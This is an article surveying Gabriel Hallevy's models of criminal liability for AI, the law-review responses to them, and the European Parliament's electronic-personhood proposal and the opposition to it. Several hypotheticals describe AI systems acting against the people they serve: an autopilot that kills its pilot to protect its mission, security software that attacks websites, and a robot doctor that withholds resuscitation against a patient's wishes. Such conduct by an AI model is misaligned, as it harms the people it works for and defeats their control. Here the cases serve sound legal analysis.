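# Gabriel Hallevy's influence on AI crime scholarship and the electronic personhood debate

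## Hallevy's three models of criminal liability for AI, 2010–2015

Legal theorists who study criminal liability for artificial intelligence ask whom a court may convict when an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The obvious candidates are the people who programmed or used the system. Gabriel Hallevy, a professor of criminal law at Ono Academic College in Israel, argued that courts could also convict the system itself. In 2010 he proposed three models of liability, two with a human defendant and one with a machine as the defendant. He held that courts could use all three without changing the basic definitions of criminal law. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", with a legal status of their own. This proposal is easy to confuse with Hallevy's, but the Parliament was mostly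 concerned with paying for damage, while Hallevy wrote about guilt and punishment.

Hallevy set out the three models in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), published in the Akron Intellectual Property Journal. In *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, a companion article published the same year in a Syracuse law journal, he attributed most people's fear of robots to the fact that robots are not subject to criminal law. His book *When Robots Kill* (2013), written partly for readers outside law schools, dealt only with physical robots that commit homicide. He extended the theory to software, to every type of offence and to complicity in a second book, *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015).

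Hallevy's scheme has barely changed since the Akron article. Müslüm Fincan, a Turkish lawyer, translated the article with Hallevy's permission as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018). Hallevy restated the same three models in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (2019), and his version in a 2024 conference volume still cites many of the American cases he used in 2010.

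### The death at Kawasaki

The Akron article opens with Hallevy's account of a killing at a Japanese motorcycle factory in 1981. In his telling, an AI robot mistook a 37-year-old worker for a threat to its mission and calculated that the best way to remove the threat was to push him into an adjacent machine. It did so with its hydraulic arm, then went back to work. Hallevy asks who will answer for this cold-blooded and premeditated killing.

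Other accounts describe an industrial accident. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1997), the philosopher Daniel Dennett summarised a newspaper cutting from December 1981. A malfunctioning robotic arm at the Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi had pushed a repairman against a gearwheel-milling machine and crushed him. He had not followed the instructions for shutting the arm down before he entered its workspace. IFLScience's *The first person ever killed by a robot died 45 years ago*, which calls Hallevy's account sensational, names the repairman as Kenji Urada and reports that he jumped a chain-fence barrier and accidentally switched the robot on.

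The two accounts differ on some details (a botched shutdown in one, an accidental start in the other), but in both the arm moved because it had power and a man stood in the way. Neither contains anything like a robot identifying threats or weighing options. For his version, Hallevy cites a 2009 article on robot safety by Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun, not a report of the accident. The cutting dates from the year of the death, and the accident version is much more believable. The difference matters to his argument because a robot would need something resembling a guilty mind to pick out a threat and plan its removal, but not to move because nobody had switched it off.

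Later writers still repeated Hallevy's version. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) took the story from his 2013 book for their Atlantic article, *Robots Are Already Killing People*. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022), in *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability*, listed it among recorded deaths caused by robots and included the details about the mission and the threat. A text in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes the robot as identifying Urada as a threat "for some reason" and does not mention Hallevy at that point.

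### What a crime requires

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into two elements. The *actus reus*, or external element, is an act or omission, along with any circumstances and results that the definition of the offence includes. The *mens rea* is the mental element. Hallevy ranks knowledge as the highest mental requirement, though some offences also require a specific intention. Negligence ranks lower, as does strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

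Hallevy's theory rests on the claim that anyone or anything that satisfies both elements of an offence, the act and the mental state (mens rea), is liable for it, and that nothing else is required. A spider can act but cannot form mens rea, so its bite is not a crime. A parrot can repeat a defamatory sentence without having the state of mind that libel requires. Humans and companies can meet both requirements, and Hallevy asks whether an "AI entity" (his term for an AI system or robot considered as a possible offender) can too.

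Legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights or duties in law, is less central to Hallevy's argument than one might expect. Companies have this status as well as human beings. Hallevy starts from the elements of the offence rather than from whether a machine deserves personhood. If the machine meets those elements, he thinks it belongs under criminal law like any other legal entity.

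Hallevy bases his account of AI on five marks of an intelligent entity that the computer scientist Roger Schank listed in 1987: communication, knowledge of itself, knowledge of the world, goal-driven behaviour and creativity. Creativity here only means trying something else when the first attempt fails. For example, a fly keeps hitting a window pane, while an AI robot tries the door. Hallevy says that most AI entities have all five marks by definition, which was a generous assessment in 2010. In a footnote, he reports that an IBM algorithm announced in 2009 had the thinking abilities of a cat.

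### Perpetration-via-another

In Hallevy's first model, the AI entity is a tool. Under a long-standing rule of criminal law, a person who gets a child, or someone without mental capacity, to commit an offence is the perpetrator, and the child is an "innocent agent" who bears no guilt. Hallevy puts the AI entity in the child's place. The machine performs the act, the human supplies the intent, and a court treats the act as if the human had performed it.

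The human may be a programmer or a user. Hallevy imagines a programmer who places a robot in a factory with software designed to burn the building down at night, when nobody is there, and an owner who orders a servant-robot to attack anyone who enters the house. Neither person physically commits the offense, but each has the intent that arson or assault requires. For legal purposes, the robot is no different from a burglar's screwdriver or a dog whose master sets it on a trespasser, and it has no criminal liability.

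The perpetration-via-another model covers offenders who use an older system without advanced capabilities, or a newer one without using its advanced capabilities. It does not cover a system that commits an offence based on its own accumulated experience, or one that commits an offence its software was not designed to commit. Hallevy also excludes a "semi-innocent agent", which has some understanding of its own.

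### The natural-probable-consequence model

The second model covers crimes that nobody intended. Hallevy's main example is an automatic pilot programmed to protect its mission. The human pilot switches it on, sees a storm ahead and tries to turn back. The system treats this as a threat to the mission and kills him by cutting off his air supply or firing the ejection seat. This closely resembles the Kawasaki story as Hallevy tells it. In a second example, security software determines that the best defence against online threats is to enter dangerous websites and destroy the software it finds there, which is a computer offence the programmer never intended.

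Hallevy borrows the rule for these cases from accomplice law. When several people plan one crime and one of them commits another, courts in many American jurisdictions hold the rest liable for it if it was a natural and probable consequence of the plan. Applied to AI, the rule makes a programmer or user liable for an offence they did not know was coming, if a reasonable person in that position should have known. Hallevy writes at one point that the programmer or user must know the offence to be a natural, probable consequence of their conduct, but the surrounding passages make clear that negligence is enough.

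A programmer's liability depends on whether they planned a crime. A programmer who carelessly gave the automatic pilot a mission to defend, without any limit on taking human life, had no criminal plan. They are guilty of negligent homicide at most, and only where the legal system has that offence. They cannot be guilty of murder, which requires knowledge or intent.

A programmer who fails to foresee a robot's crime may face only a minor conviction, but can face a very serious one if they had planned a different crime. Suppose someone programs a robot to rob a bank, with no instruction to kill, and the robot kills a person who resists. Hallevy thinks that negligence understates the danger the programmer created. The programmer is therefore liable for the robbery and also for the killing, as manslaughter or murder, just as if the killing had been deliberate.

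This model also has a limit. If no reasonable programmer or user could have foreseen the offence, there was no negligence, and neither of the models that convict humans applies. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the name "responsibility gap" to this problem, where a machine causes harm and no human meets the conditions for being held responsible. He was writing about machines that learn as they operate, so that their makers can no longer predict what they will do.

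### Direct liability

In the third model, the AI entity is itself the offender, and its liability does not depend on any programmer or user. Hallevy begins with the actus reus, the easier element to establish. A robot that moves its hydraulic arm and hits a bystander has performed the act that assault requires. Omissions are even simpler, because inaction is enough if the machine had a duty to act.

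Hallevy concedes that the mental element is the real legal difficulty in most cases. He defines knowledge as the sensory reception of factual data together with the understanding of that data. Cameras, microphones and touch sensors receive the data, and he says that a processor's analysis of it is not very different from what the brain does with signals from the eyes and ears. He asserts this more than he argues for it, yet everything else depends on it, because anyone who denies that analyzing data amounts to understanding it has no need to accept the rest.

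Specific intent is the aim that some event should occur, such as a particular person's death in the case of murder. Hallevy holds that a machine can have specific intent because it can act to reach a goal, whether or not a programmer gave it that goal. His later books also use a rule that lets a court presume intent when an offender foresaw a result as very probable and went ahead anyway. A system that estimates the likely results of its actions and acts on those estimates could satisfy this rule without aiming to hurt anyone.

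Hallevy grants that the software of his day had no love, hatred or jealousy, and accepts that a machine could not commit offences that depend on such emotions, such as hate crimes, but few offences do. The philosopher Dennett (1996) had already pointed out that the legal concept of mens rea does not require an offender who can feel, in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the draft of his essay on the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

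The law excuses some people who commit a criminal act, notably young children and the mentally ill, and one could argue that it should excuse machines too. Hallevy answers that the law excuses children because they cannot tell right from wrong, whereas most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden. His source for the claim about algorithms is a 2008 article about a simulator for controlling wheeled robots. This is one of the weakest points in Hallevy's article, because a robot's ability to separate permitted from forbidden actions is far from a child's grasp of wrongdoing.

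Hallevy is more inventive about defences. He suggests treating a computer virus in the machine's operating system like intoxication, and he leaves open whether insanity could be a defence for a malfunctioning algorithm. A police robot that carries out an unlawful arrest under orders could have the same defence as a human officer, unless the order was plainly illegal.

Hallevy's models draw on the precedent of corporate criminal liability. A company has neither body nor soul, and for centuries lawyers repeated a Latin maxim that it could not commit a crime. Hallevy traces modern companies to the fourteenth century but dates the first English judgment imposing criminal liability on one to 1635. Legal doctrines later made it possible to attribute both elements of an offence to companies, and public fear of them declined. He sees no substantial legal difference between extending criminal liability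 to companies and extending it to AI. Corporate criminal liability is now ordinary. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article in Bar News, the journal of the New South Wales bar, reports that in 2019 the Australian Law Reform Commission reviewed 25 federal statutes and found 2,898 offences that could apply to corporations.

The comparison with corporations proves that a defendant need not be human. It gives less support to the claim about machine minds, because a company has employees and directors who know and intend things, while a robot has only its own processing. Critics soon raised this and other objections.

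### Using the models together

Hallevy's models can be combined, so a court may apply one, two or all three to the same events. In his view, a machine's liability is added to that of its programmer or user, and convicting the machine neither removes nor reduces theirs.

The bank robbery example shows how the models can apply together. If the robot robs the bank as instructed, the programmer is guilty of robbery under perpetration-via-another. If it also kills someone, the programmer is liable for the death under the natural-probable-consequence model. If the robot was more than an innocent agent, because it knew in Hallevy's sense what it was doing, it is also guilty of the killing under direct liability. If the programmer had no criminal plan and was only careless, the first model no longer applies and the programmer's offence is reduced to negligent homicide, but the robot's liability is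 unchanged.

Hallevy also considers machines that program other machines. If one AI entity programs a second to commit an offence, and the second is an innocent agent, the first takes the place of the human perpetrator. A court would convict it by combining perpetration-via-another with direct liability. The chain can include any number of humans and machines. Hallevy sees a social benefit in making it much harder for everyone involved to escape liability.

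### Punishing a machine

To decide how to sentence a convicted AI entity, Hallevy asks what a punishment means for a human being, how it would affect the entity, and which practical measure would have the same meaning when imposed on an AI. Courts had already made similar adjustments for companies, which cannot go to prison.

| Punishment | Its meaning for a human | Hallevy's equivalent for an AI entity |
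|---|---|---|
| Death | Loss of life, and no further offences | Deleting the software that controls it |
| Imprisonment | Loss of liberty | Taking it out of use for a fixed period |
| Suspended sentence | The threat of prison after another offence | The same entry in the criminal records |
| Community service | Compulsory work for the community | Work for the public benefit |
| Fine | Loss of property | Payment if it owns property, otherwise work for the public |

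Deletion is the most convincing of the punishments Hallevy proposes for AI. Its purpose is incapacitation, and a deleted program cannot offend again. Time out of use has the same effect while it lasts. The suspended sentence is less convincing because its purpose, by Hallevy's own account, is deterrence, which works only on an offender that takes threats into account. Yet he says the sentence works identically for humans and machines because it exists only on paper. Fines and community service raise a further problem because most AI entities own nothing and belong to somebody else. If a robot were sentenced to a year of public service, its owner would bear the loss.

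*When robots break the law* (2015), an article about Hallevy's ideas reposted by Hot Air, uses the example of a robot butler that cuts in line at a pharmacy to illustrate the problem of punishing a machine. Fifty lashes might satisfy the people waiting behind it but would mean nothing to an unfeeling machine. Hallevy devoted a chapter of the 2015 book to this problem. The chapter discusses retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation, and then the purposes relevant to AI.

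### The 2015 preface

The Akron article reads as advocacy. Hallevy concludes that it would be outrageous to leave AI entities outside the law, as companies once were, and asks what else is needed. Five years and dozens of comments later, he is more guarded in the preface to the 2015 book, where he allows that "perhaps, no criminal liability should be imposed" on machines for the time being. He adds that the "odd consequence" of holding machines liable cannot be avoided as long as the basic definitions of criminal law stay the same.

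By 2015, Hallevy's direct liability model no longer required him to argue that convicting a robot was a good idea, only that lawyers who disliked the result would have to find and change the definition that produced it. This position is easier to defend than his 2010 one, but it still assumes that machines meet the existing definitions. For mens rea, that depends on whether a processor that analyses data knows anything.

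## How law reviews answered the models, 2015–2019

Hallevy never says exactly which machines could be guilty of a crime. In *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, her 2015 review of *When Robots Kill*, Charney credited him as the first to set out how existing criminal law could apply to AI. But she complained that he calls the machines a court could convict "strong AI" and leaves readers to piece together what the term means. The omission matters because machines of varying ability can commit the physical act, but only the more advanced ones have the processing capacity for awareness and volition. Hallevy holds that even negligence and strict liability require an offender capable of awareness, so a prosecutor could not avoid the problem by charging a lesser offence.

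Charney added that the AI of 2015 fell short of the standard Hallevy described. That objection weakens as machines improve. The missing threshold is a more lasting problem, because a court would still need a test to apply even to a very capable machine.

### Blame and the people behind the machine

In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), Gless, Silverman and Weigend argued against convicting present-day robots, but they do not cite Hallevy and were not answering him. They wrote about self-driving cars and concentrated on German law, which did not recognise criminal liability even for companies. They reasoned that if robot liability could fit into German law, it could fit anywhere.

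In their view, whether a robot can act depends on how an act is defined. A thin definition covers any physical movement that another agent has not conclusively determined, so a learning robot may qualify. A thick definition also requires the actor to set its own goals, which they thought no robot of 2016 could do. Hallevy's example of a robot hitting a bystander with its hydraulic arm relies only on the thin definition.

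German courts treat blameworthiness as a constitutional requirement, and in 1952 the Federal Court of Justice explained that the law may blame adults because they can choose right over wrong. Gless and colleagues argued that robots cannot make this choice because they have no conscience, do not reflect on whether their actions are good or bad, and cannot understand themselves as having a past and a future. They reached the same result under a more functional German theory, in which a conviction serves to restore public trust in the law that the offender broke. Under this theory, a crime challenges a law only if the offender can take part in an argument about right and wrong, which neither a small child nor a robot can do.

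Hallevy replies to objections of this kind that morality is not a condition of criminal liability. A thief who sees nothing wrong with stealing is still a thief. This is true, but Gless and colleagues require only that the offender be able to recognise wrongdoing, not that the offender hold any particular moral view. A young child may lack this capacity and still act intentionally. To show that machines have the capacity, Hallevy has to rely on his thinly sourced claim that algorithms can tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.

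Gless and colleagues did not rule out that robots could be guilty in the future. Programmers might give a robot a system of "merits" and "demerits" for its decisions, and a robot that could recognise its own action as undesirable might deserve blame in an adapted sense. It would also have to understand punishment, a subject on which they differ sharply from Hallevy. They doubted that destroying a machine with no will to live affects it as the death penalty affects a person, even if the two may look alike to a human observer.

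On human liability for deliberate crimes, Gless and colleagues reached the same result as Hallevy's perpetration-via-another model, but they differed from him on carelessness. Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model applies only if a reasonable person could have foreseen the offence. Gless and colleagues pointed out that the maker of a self-teaching machine can always foresee that it might do something unexpected. They compared the maker to a zoo manager who releases a tiger and then pleads that nobody can control a wild animal. Taken to its logical conclusion, this reasoning would make manufacturers, programmers and owners liable for almost any harm and drive useful robots off the market.

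Gless and colleagues therefore proposed a lower duty of care for robots that bring large benefits. A manufacturer would have to test a self-driving car extensively, monitor how it learns, respond to customers' reports at once and take the car off the market if reprogramming did not fix a fault. If the car still killed someone, a manufacturer that had done all this would have committed no crime, and the death would result from a risk that society had agreed to accept. The proposal deliberately leaves nobody to convict for some deaths. Gless and colleagues noted that 3,377 people died on German roads in 2014, mostly through human error, so self-driving cars could cause some deaths and still reduce the total. Makers of robots with less social value, such as toys, would face a stricter standard.

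### The wish to punish someone

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer, and that they will increasingly not find one when robots cause the harm. He does not cite Hallevy. He builds on Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap, which he thinks conflates two problems. The first is that nobody may have a duty to pay the victim, which lawmakers can fix with strict liability or an insurance fund. The second, which Danaher calls the retribution gap, is that people may want to see someone suffer for what happened when no suitable person exists, and money does not solve this.

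His argument rests partly on psychology experiments by Carlsmith and Darley, from which he concludes that people punish according to what they think an offender deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. Robots will cause more harm as they take over more work, but they probably lack the mental capacities that would make blame appropriate. Their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. If a large team built the robot, each member's share of the blame may be far too small to match a death.

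Danaher considers whether something close to Hallevy's proposal, convicting the robot itself, would satisfy people. His example is the scene in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Hinds and her co-authors found in experiments that people hold a robot more responsible when it has more autonomy or looks more human, and less responsible when it explains what it is doing. But a robot's looks have nothing to do with its guilt, and Danaher warns that a company could design robots to attract blame that belongs to the company. This is a serious problem for direct liability. Hallevy insists that convicting a machine does not reduce its programmer's guilt, but an angry public may stop looking for others to blame once the machine is convicted.

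Danaher also considers making senior managers answer for their company's robots, as military commanders answer for their troops. This could fill the gap, but it risks punishing people who do not deserve it. His example is the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed for war crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although he allegedly knew nothing about them. If the gap stays open, Danaher expects scapegoating and a loss of respect for the law. He also sees an opportunity for people who want to abandon retribution.

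Kim's *Artificial intelligence and crime* (2017), an honours research paper at Victoria University of Wellington, likewise ties criminal law to what society expects of it. Kim uses Hallevy's term "AI entities" and concludes that existing criminal law fits them badly, because AI is hard to define and the purposes of sentencing are too deeply rooted in human society to apply to machines. Kim also argues that a machine cannot have mens rea because criminal liability has always assumed a human offender. This overstates the history, since American courts have convicted companies for more than a century. Kim considers corporate liability but judges it unsuitable for non-humans, and so in effect rejects the precedent Hallevy relies on most.

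### Hu's conditions for a guilty robot

Hallevy's Akron article lacks both a test for which robots could be guilty and much of a reason to punish them. Hu (2019), in *Robot Criminals*, supplied both. She would allow criminal liability only for a robot that meets three conditions:

1. It has algorithms that can make nontrivial, morally relevant decisions.
2. It can communicate its moral decisions to humans.
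3. It has permission to act on its environment without immediate human supervision.

*Robot Criminal Liability Revisited* (Hu 2018) illustrates such decisions with a robot doctor that weighs the costs and benefits of each procedure for its patients. It deliberately withholds resuscitation from a dying man, against his wishes and his family's, because it calculates only a 0.1% chance that he would live another week. The robotic arm at Kawasaki made no decision like this and could not have explained one, so Hu's conditions would exclude it. The second condition is the hardest to apply, because a machine might produce a plausible explanation that had little to do with how it reached its decision.

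Hu gives several reasons for convicting a robot that meets the conditions. A conviction censures wrongful conduct and can ease the emotional harm to victims. It may be the only conviction available, since sometimes no human is sufficiently at fault. It may also help investigators identify any people at fault, and encourage those who deal with robots to police themselves. Like Hallevy, she would not let manufacturers, trainers or owners escape their own liability.

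Her strategy nevertheless differs from Hallevy's. He says that morality does not matter, while Hu accepts that it does and argues that some robots could count as moral agents on a less human-centred view of moral agency. This answers Gless and colleagues more directly. It also helps with Danaher's worry about scapegoats, because Hu would comfort victims only by convicting robots that had made a wrong moral decision. But her case depends on the less human-centred view, and anyone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness will reject it.

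### The case for punishing AI, and against it

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and Sarch describe Hallevy as perhaps the best-known defender of punishing AI. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace and had its purchases sent to a Swiss gallery. Swiss police seized the program, along with the Ecstasy and the Hungarian passport it had bought, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a program that shops for student dormitories and learns to buy Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. Volunteers around the world might have written its code, and it might have no owner.

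Abbott and Sarch call an AI crime reducible if it comes down to something a person did, and they think almost all AI crimes are. The case for punishing a machine is strongest in the remainder, which they call "Hard AI Crimes". Suppose two expert programmers each contribute code to a self-driving car, and the two pieces interact so that the car deliberately hits people in striped shirts. If neither programmer could reasonably have foreseen this, neither is even negligent. In other hard cases, so many people worked on the system, or worked on it so long ago, that tracing the harm to individuals would be impractical. In still others, several people were careless, but none enough to deserve a conviction.

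Abbott and Sarch would accept punishing AI only if the benefits outweigh the costs, if the punishment respects limits such as not punishing anyone more than they deserve, and if nothing else would work better. One benefit they find is deterrence. The philosopher Peter Asaro had objected that punishment deters only agents that can recognize their own choices as similar to those for which others were punished. Abbott and Sarch agree that AI is unlikely to respond to threats, but argue that its developers and owners will. Someone who stands to lose a valuable system to a "robot death penalty" has a reason to build a safer one. They also see a possible benefit to victims, citing Christina Mulligan's argument that revenge against a robot could give psychological satisfaction to the people it harmed.

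Abbott and Sarch also address a requirement that Hallevy's reply about morality leaves out, which is that an offender must have the capacity for culpability. They note that American law has a defence for people whose mental defect leaves them unable to appreciate the criminality of their conduct or to obey the law. To meet this challenge for AI, they suggest that courts could attribute a human's mental state to the machine, use strict liability offences, or look for mens rea in the machine directly. None of these options requires a conscious robot, because Abbott and Sarch treat culpability as a legal concept that can differ from moral responsibility. Their argument for Hallevy's conclusion is more careful than his own comparison between processors and brains.

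Even so, they reject punishing AI because it could confuse the basic concepts of criminal law, send the wrong message about who counts as a wrongdoer and hurt innocent people connected with the machine. It could also lead to "rights creep", in which machines that can be guilty begin to acquire rights. And it would require radical legal changes, whereas Hallevy thought none were needed.

Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, along with possibly expanded civil liability, which they consider more proportionate and less disruptive. This fits their account of deterrence. If the point of punishing a machine is to influence its developers and owners, the law can pressure them without putting the machine on trial. Civil liability does less to close the retribution gap, because it compensates the victim without condemning anyone.

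### Are robots like companies?

Hallevy, Hu, and Abbott and Sarch all rely on the precedent of corporate criminal liability, and the strength of that precedent depends on how courts convict companies. Gless and colleagues explain the American rules. Under *respondeat superior*, a company is liable for a crime that its agent commits on its behalf, for its benefit and within the agent's authority. Some states follow the stricter Model Penal Code, a template for state legislation, which for certain crimes requires the conduct of a senior manager. Ordinarily, then, a person is guilty and the law attributes that person's guilt to the company.

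A court could attribute a programmer's guilt to a robot in the same way, but only if the programmer is guilty, and in that case the court can convict the programmer. This version of the analogy fails for Hard AI Crimes, the cases where direct liability would be useful, because no human is guilty and there is no guilt to attribute.

Hu has a better version, which compares a robot's moral algorithms to a company's internal decision structure. She argues that if a company acts intentionally when it follows its own procedures, then a robot acts intentionally when it follows its algorithms. Abbott and Sarch note that companies can face criminal charges when their defective procedures cause harm that is hard to trace to individual wrongdoers. Swiss law partly follows this approach. It allows a business to be fined up to five million francs when someone in it commits an offence and poor governance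 makes it impossible to tell who.

These examples show that the law can find fault in an organisation as well as in a single mind. But people write a company's procedures and carry them out, and in the Swiss case somebody did commit the offence, even if nobody can say who. A self-driving car whose code interacts unpredictably is not much like a badly run compliance department. Hu's argument is also conditional. If the law has reason to treat companies as moral agents, it has reason to treat sophisticated robots the same way, but a German lawyer could reject the premise about companies.

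The resemblance between companies and robots is closer in punishment. Gless and colleagues point out that a fine on a company is aimed at its shareholders, members and managers, and a fine on a robot would likewise fall on its owner or on a fund. That helps explain why punishing a machine might deter people, but it does not make the machine guilty. Danaher doubts that companies are a good model even for satisfying the public's desire for punishment. After the 2008 financial crisis, people wanted individual bankers and chief executives to suffer, and fines on the banks did not satisfy them.

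Gless and colleagues thought American law might accommodate robots much as it had accommodated companies. That precedent suggests lawmakers could create criminal liability for machines, but it would have to show more to support Hallevy's claim that existing law already covers them.

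## The European proposal for electronic persons and the opposition to it, 2016–2026

While legal scholars argued over whether a robot could be guilty, members of the European Parliament considered who should pay when a robot injures someone or breaks something. The Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group, was responsible for the draft report, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, dated 31 May 2016.

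Delvaux started from a gap in the law of damages. The ordinary rules work if a victim can trace the harm to a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, a victim must prove the damage, a defect and the link between them. But a robot that learns from its own experience might hurt someone even though it has no defect and no one was careless. For such cases, Delvaux's draft included strict liability and an insurance fund, both of which Danaher also suggested that year. Delvaux also asked the Commission to study a bolder idea, a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They would have "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good any damage they caused.

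The draft partly treated robots as economic actors. Besides paying victims, a compensation fund could receive investments, donations and payments for a robot's services. German industry disliked the plan. Fortune (2016) quoted Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, a German engineering association, who thought that electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10, and that the rules would stunt robotics development.

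### Nevejans's study for the Parliament

The legal affairs committee also commissioned a study of the draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the Université d'Artois in France. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, finished in October 2016, she welcomed the attempt to write liability rules for autonomous robots but rejected electronic persons as unhelpful and inappropriate.

Nevejans's main argument compares robots with companies, which can act in law only because human beings act for them. If a human also acts for the robot, she argued, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If no human does, the robot has to act in law alone, which a machine without consciousness or a will of its own cannot do. She dismisses the first case too quickly. A company is also a fiction, and people find it useful because it keeps the company's money and debts separate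 from their own. An electronic person could do the same, so the question is whether that separation is desirable.

Nevejans also asked which rights robots would gain from legal personality, such as whether an agricultural robot could demand leave, or a care robot a salary before it looked after an elderly person. The draft itself had mentioned payments to robots, though the examples sound far-fetched. This is mostly an objection to loose drafting, because a company has legal personality without having a right to retire.

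Her practical objection is harder to answer. If the purpose of electronic personhood is to compensate victims, compulsory insurance backed by a fund does that better, and nobody has to decide what a robot is. She wanted only humans to be held responsible for robots. The designer would be liable for a faulty algorithm, and the user or owner for harm the robot caused during use or learning. If several shops had hired the same robot and nobody could tell which had taught it the harmful behaviour, the firm that leased it out would be liable.

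### What the Parliament adopted

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), in which members kept the idea of electronic persons but weakened it. The vote was 451 in favour and 138 against, with 20 abstentions, according to the official summary, also titled *Civil law rules on robotics*.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
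|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | A status with "specific rights and obligations" | A status "in the long run", with a responsibility to make good damage |
| A more autonomous robot | Other parties bear less responsibility | Its trainer bears more responsibility |
| The compensation fund | Pays victims and also holds money in the robot's interest | Pays victims |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as the rule | The Commission decides between strict liability and a "risk management" approach |

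Under strict liability, a victim has to prove only that damage occurred and that the robot caused it. The risk management approach places liability on whoever was able to minimise the risk.

The most important change was to the rule on autonomy. In the draft, humans became less responsible as robots became more capable. Paragraph 56 of the resolution instead makes the person who trained the robot more responsible, and members added that, at least for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". They also replaced the phrase "robots' civil liability" with "civil liability for damage caused by robots". Nevejans had objected to the earlier wording because it implied that a robot could itself be liable. Members moved towards her position, though this does not prove that they were following her advice. When they cut the robot's financial interests from the clause on the fund,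 they carelessly left a sentence with a "not only" and no "but also".

Electronic persons appear in paragraph 59(f), the last of six options that the Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider". The other five were:

- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, as for cars;
- a compensation fund for damage that insurance does not cover;
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
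- a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, paid for by a single fee or regular contributions;
- a public register in which each robot's number would lead to the details of its fund.

All five concern money, and a legislature could adopt them together without making any robot a person. In the annex describing the law it wanted, the Parliament asked for insurance and a fund but did not mention electronic persons. Under its proposed code of conduct for robotics engineers, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents.

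The resolution was also only a request. Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* explained that the Commission could refuse to propose a law but had to give reasons if it did. Much of the later coverage missed this. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), for example, described a Parliament report under which robots "should be granted" electronic personalities.

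### The case for a robot with its own money

The best argument for electronic persons is that an injured person could be compensated without first finding a human to blame. A delivery robot that has learned its own routes might knock down a pedestrian even though the maker tested it properly, the owner used it properly and nobody can find a defect. Under rules that require fault or a defect, the pedestrian would get nothing. If the robot had its own fund, the pedestrian could claim against that. Some manufacturers supported the idea. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, quoted Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, who wanted robots to have some form of legal personality "like companies have". Supporters suggested that the wealth a robot accumulated could pay for its insurance.

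Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, found an older model in Roman law. The head of a Roman household could give a slave money or property, called a *peculium*, to trade with. People who did business with the slave could claim against the *peculium*, and the slave's bad bargains did not ruin the master. In *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018), Pagallo proposed a digital version for shared self-driving cars, comparable to the public funds that already compensate some victims of road accidents.

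Pagallo did not think this required personhood. He distinguished a legal person, which has rights and duties of its own, from an accountable agent, which can create rights and obligations in business. Roman law treated slaves as things, yet they made contracts. The European Union existed for almost two decades without legal personality. He complained that the Parliament had not made clear which status it meant. He recommended dropping full personhood for the time being while testing new kinds of accountability in practice. His model was Japan, which has set up special zones for testing robots.

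The delivery robot example strongly supports creating a fund but only weakly supports electronic personhood. Making the robot a person would let the pedestrian sue it, but would not put money in its account. Pagallo also reports a warning by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that a robot's account can run out of money, leaving victims with a defendant that cannot pay.

### The 2018 open letter

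In early 2018 the Commission was preparing its first strategy on AI, and Nevejans feared that it would include electronic persons. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), she asked colleagues to sign a letter of protest modelled on one of Elon Musk's. She told them that the Parliament had proposed legal personality for robots, although it had only requested a study of the idea.

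The letter is dated 5 April 2018, according to TechSPARK. It had 156 signatories from 14 countries when Delcker reported on it on 11 April, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) reported 257 by 8 June. The signatories included computer scientists, lawyers, ethicists and company heads. Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, quoted them as calling the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

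UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reprinted the full text. The signatories wanted European rules on robots but objected specifically to paragraph 59(f). On technical grounds, they argued that the Parliament had wrongly assumed nobody could prove liability for damage by self-learning robots. They blamed this assumption on science fiction, sensational press announcements and, in the English wording Gizmodo quoted, "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots". Their argument was fair for the robots of 2018, but it depends on what robots can do, so it cannot settle the question permanently.

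Their legal argument was that none of the available models fits:

- If robots had the status of natural persons, they would hold human rights such as dignity and citizenship, in conflict with the rights of humans.
- If they had the status of companies, there would have to be human beings behind them to represent and direct them, and the signatories said a robot has none.
- A trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, is complicated and would still need a human trustee.

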